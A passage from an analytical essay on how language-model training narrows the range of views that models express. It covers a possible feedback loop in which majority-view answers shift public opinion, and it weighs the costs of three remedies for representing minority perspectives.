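| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

The reasoning version lost much of its variety early on, probably because it had learned from examples written by only two other models. On a set of conversations that included value-laden topics, it lost 78% of its variety, and telling it to answer without reasoning first did not restore it.

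Some of this loss is an improvement, since a model that stops giving wrong answers becomes less varied. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of the apparent loss to models dropping irrelevant or unhelpful material and giving longer answers that combine the content of several shorter ones. Each answer could then tell the user more, even though the answers vary less. This is a fair objection to measuring the loss by how much answers differ, but combined answers can still leave a lot out, as the coverage score of 0.39 shows.

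### Could the rule create the consensus it measures?

If a model gives only the majority view, it may persuade some of the minority, which would make the next poll more one-sided. Suppose 24% of adults hold a view, and the model gives a balanced answer only when a minority view has at least 25% support. If half of the people who hold the view ask about it each year, and one in ten of those who ask gives it up, support falls to about 14% after ten years. A view that started at 26% would get a balanced answer and might keep its supporters. The decline is good if the minority is wrong about a fact, but the poll would look the same if the minority were right.

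Some steps in this feedback loop have better evidence than others. Experiments show that models can change people's opinions by arguing for a side, but there is much less evidence on whether ordinary answers do. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Heavy use of the chatbot was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, so those with weak opinions may have relied on it more. The essays also don't show whether the writers' opinions changed.

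The altered views must then reach the data that developers use. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that people pick up models' text in their own writing and conversation, which later models learn from. Some survey respondents also use chatbots to write their answers, so a developer that measures opinion may partly be measuring its own chatbot's output.

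Training can strengthen common views further if the scoring favours them. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators, including two trained on human preferences. All six tended to rate essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones, in 59–75% of debates. Common arguments may often be better, but training on these scores could teach a model to avoid rare arguments even when they are good.

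*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the whole loop mathematically. In this model, each person gathers evidence and also consults an AI that learns from everyone. People don't realise that the AI's opinion already includes their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The group settles on a false belief if *nab* is greater than 1, where *n* is the number of people, *a* is the weight the AI gives each person's belief and *b* is the weight each person gives the AI's. With 100 people and equal weights, that happens when both weights exceed 0.1.

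With 100 million users, the model predicts error if the weights are equal and above 0.0001, so it seems to predict error at almost any level of trust in AI. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. They also accept that fact-checking and AI's knowledge from other sources could pull beliefs back towards the truth. Their simulated people converged on extreme positions on all four topics tested, but each simulated person was a copy of a small language model, which may agree with an authority more readily than people do.

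Qiu and colleagues also analysed about 838,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downwards at each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence. People can also raise a narrower range of subjects without agreeing more about any of them.

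The loop is therefore plausible, but none of these studies tested a chatbot that becomes more confident as measured disagreement falls. A developer could guard against the loop by making answers more confident after a new poll only if new evidence or arguments explain the change in opinion.

### Three remedies and their costs

A developer could guarantee affected groups a minimum share of an answer, say who holds each view, or offer further perspectives on request. In a 200-word answer on the slaughter question, the costs might be:

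| Remedy | Extra length | Risk of false balance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15% of the answer for each affected group | 30 words per group | High on factual claims |
| Naming who holds the view | About 17 words | Low if the model also gives the evidence |
| Offering more on request | About 10 words | Low until the user accepts |

A minimum share would raise the supporters' space from 8 words to 30, enough to mention their view and give a reason for it. But five such groups would need 150 words. Under the fair-representation rule that Stray and colleagues suggest, a group with 4% of the population would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for 25 positions. They also point out that a coverage score rises with each added perspective, even though a longer answer is harder to read and including one group's perspective may reduce another group's approval.

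If affected groups are guaranteed a minimum share of an answer, that share should cover only what a policy would do to them and what their members value. If it also covered factual claims, parents who believe that vaccines cause autism would be guaranteed a paragraph. On the death penalty, the affected groups could include murder victims' families and wrongly convicted people. Someone would still have to decide who is affected. Opponents of ritual slaughter, for example, would include the animals, which can't be polled.

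Naming the group that holds a view is shorter and more informative than giving the view's national share. An answer could read, "Most adults oppose an exemption for ritual slaughter, but most members of the community that practises it support one." However, readers who dislike the community may dismiss its reasons, and "most" can leave out a fifth of its members. On a scientific question, the answer should also describe the state of the evidence. In 1984, a model could have answered that two doctors in Perth suspected a bacterium caused peptic ulcers, and that they had early results but no large trial.

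Offering more on request is the least burdensome option, but users can't ask for a view that they don't know exists. A specific offer, such as "I can also explain how affected religious communities see this", is therefore more useful than a general offer of other perspectives. The model must also be able to give the explanation it offers, which the results of Dierking and colleagues put in doubt for heavily one-sided training. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer perspectives once a user has revealed a belief, so the offer matters most for people who have already said what they think.

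Dierking and colleagues propose changing how models are trained. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear across a model's answers, then trains for quality while keeping the model close to that target. This could preserve a model's ability to express rare views. But if the target matched national opinion, only one answer in 25 would express a view held by 4% of the public, and users who received the other 24 might never learn of it.

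A developer could fit all three remedies into a 200-word answer to the slaughter question. The community's reasons would take 30 words, saying who holds which view would take 17, and the offer would take 10. That leaves 143 words for the majority's case, current law and what veterinary scientists know about pain.
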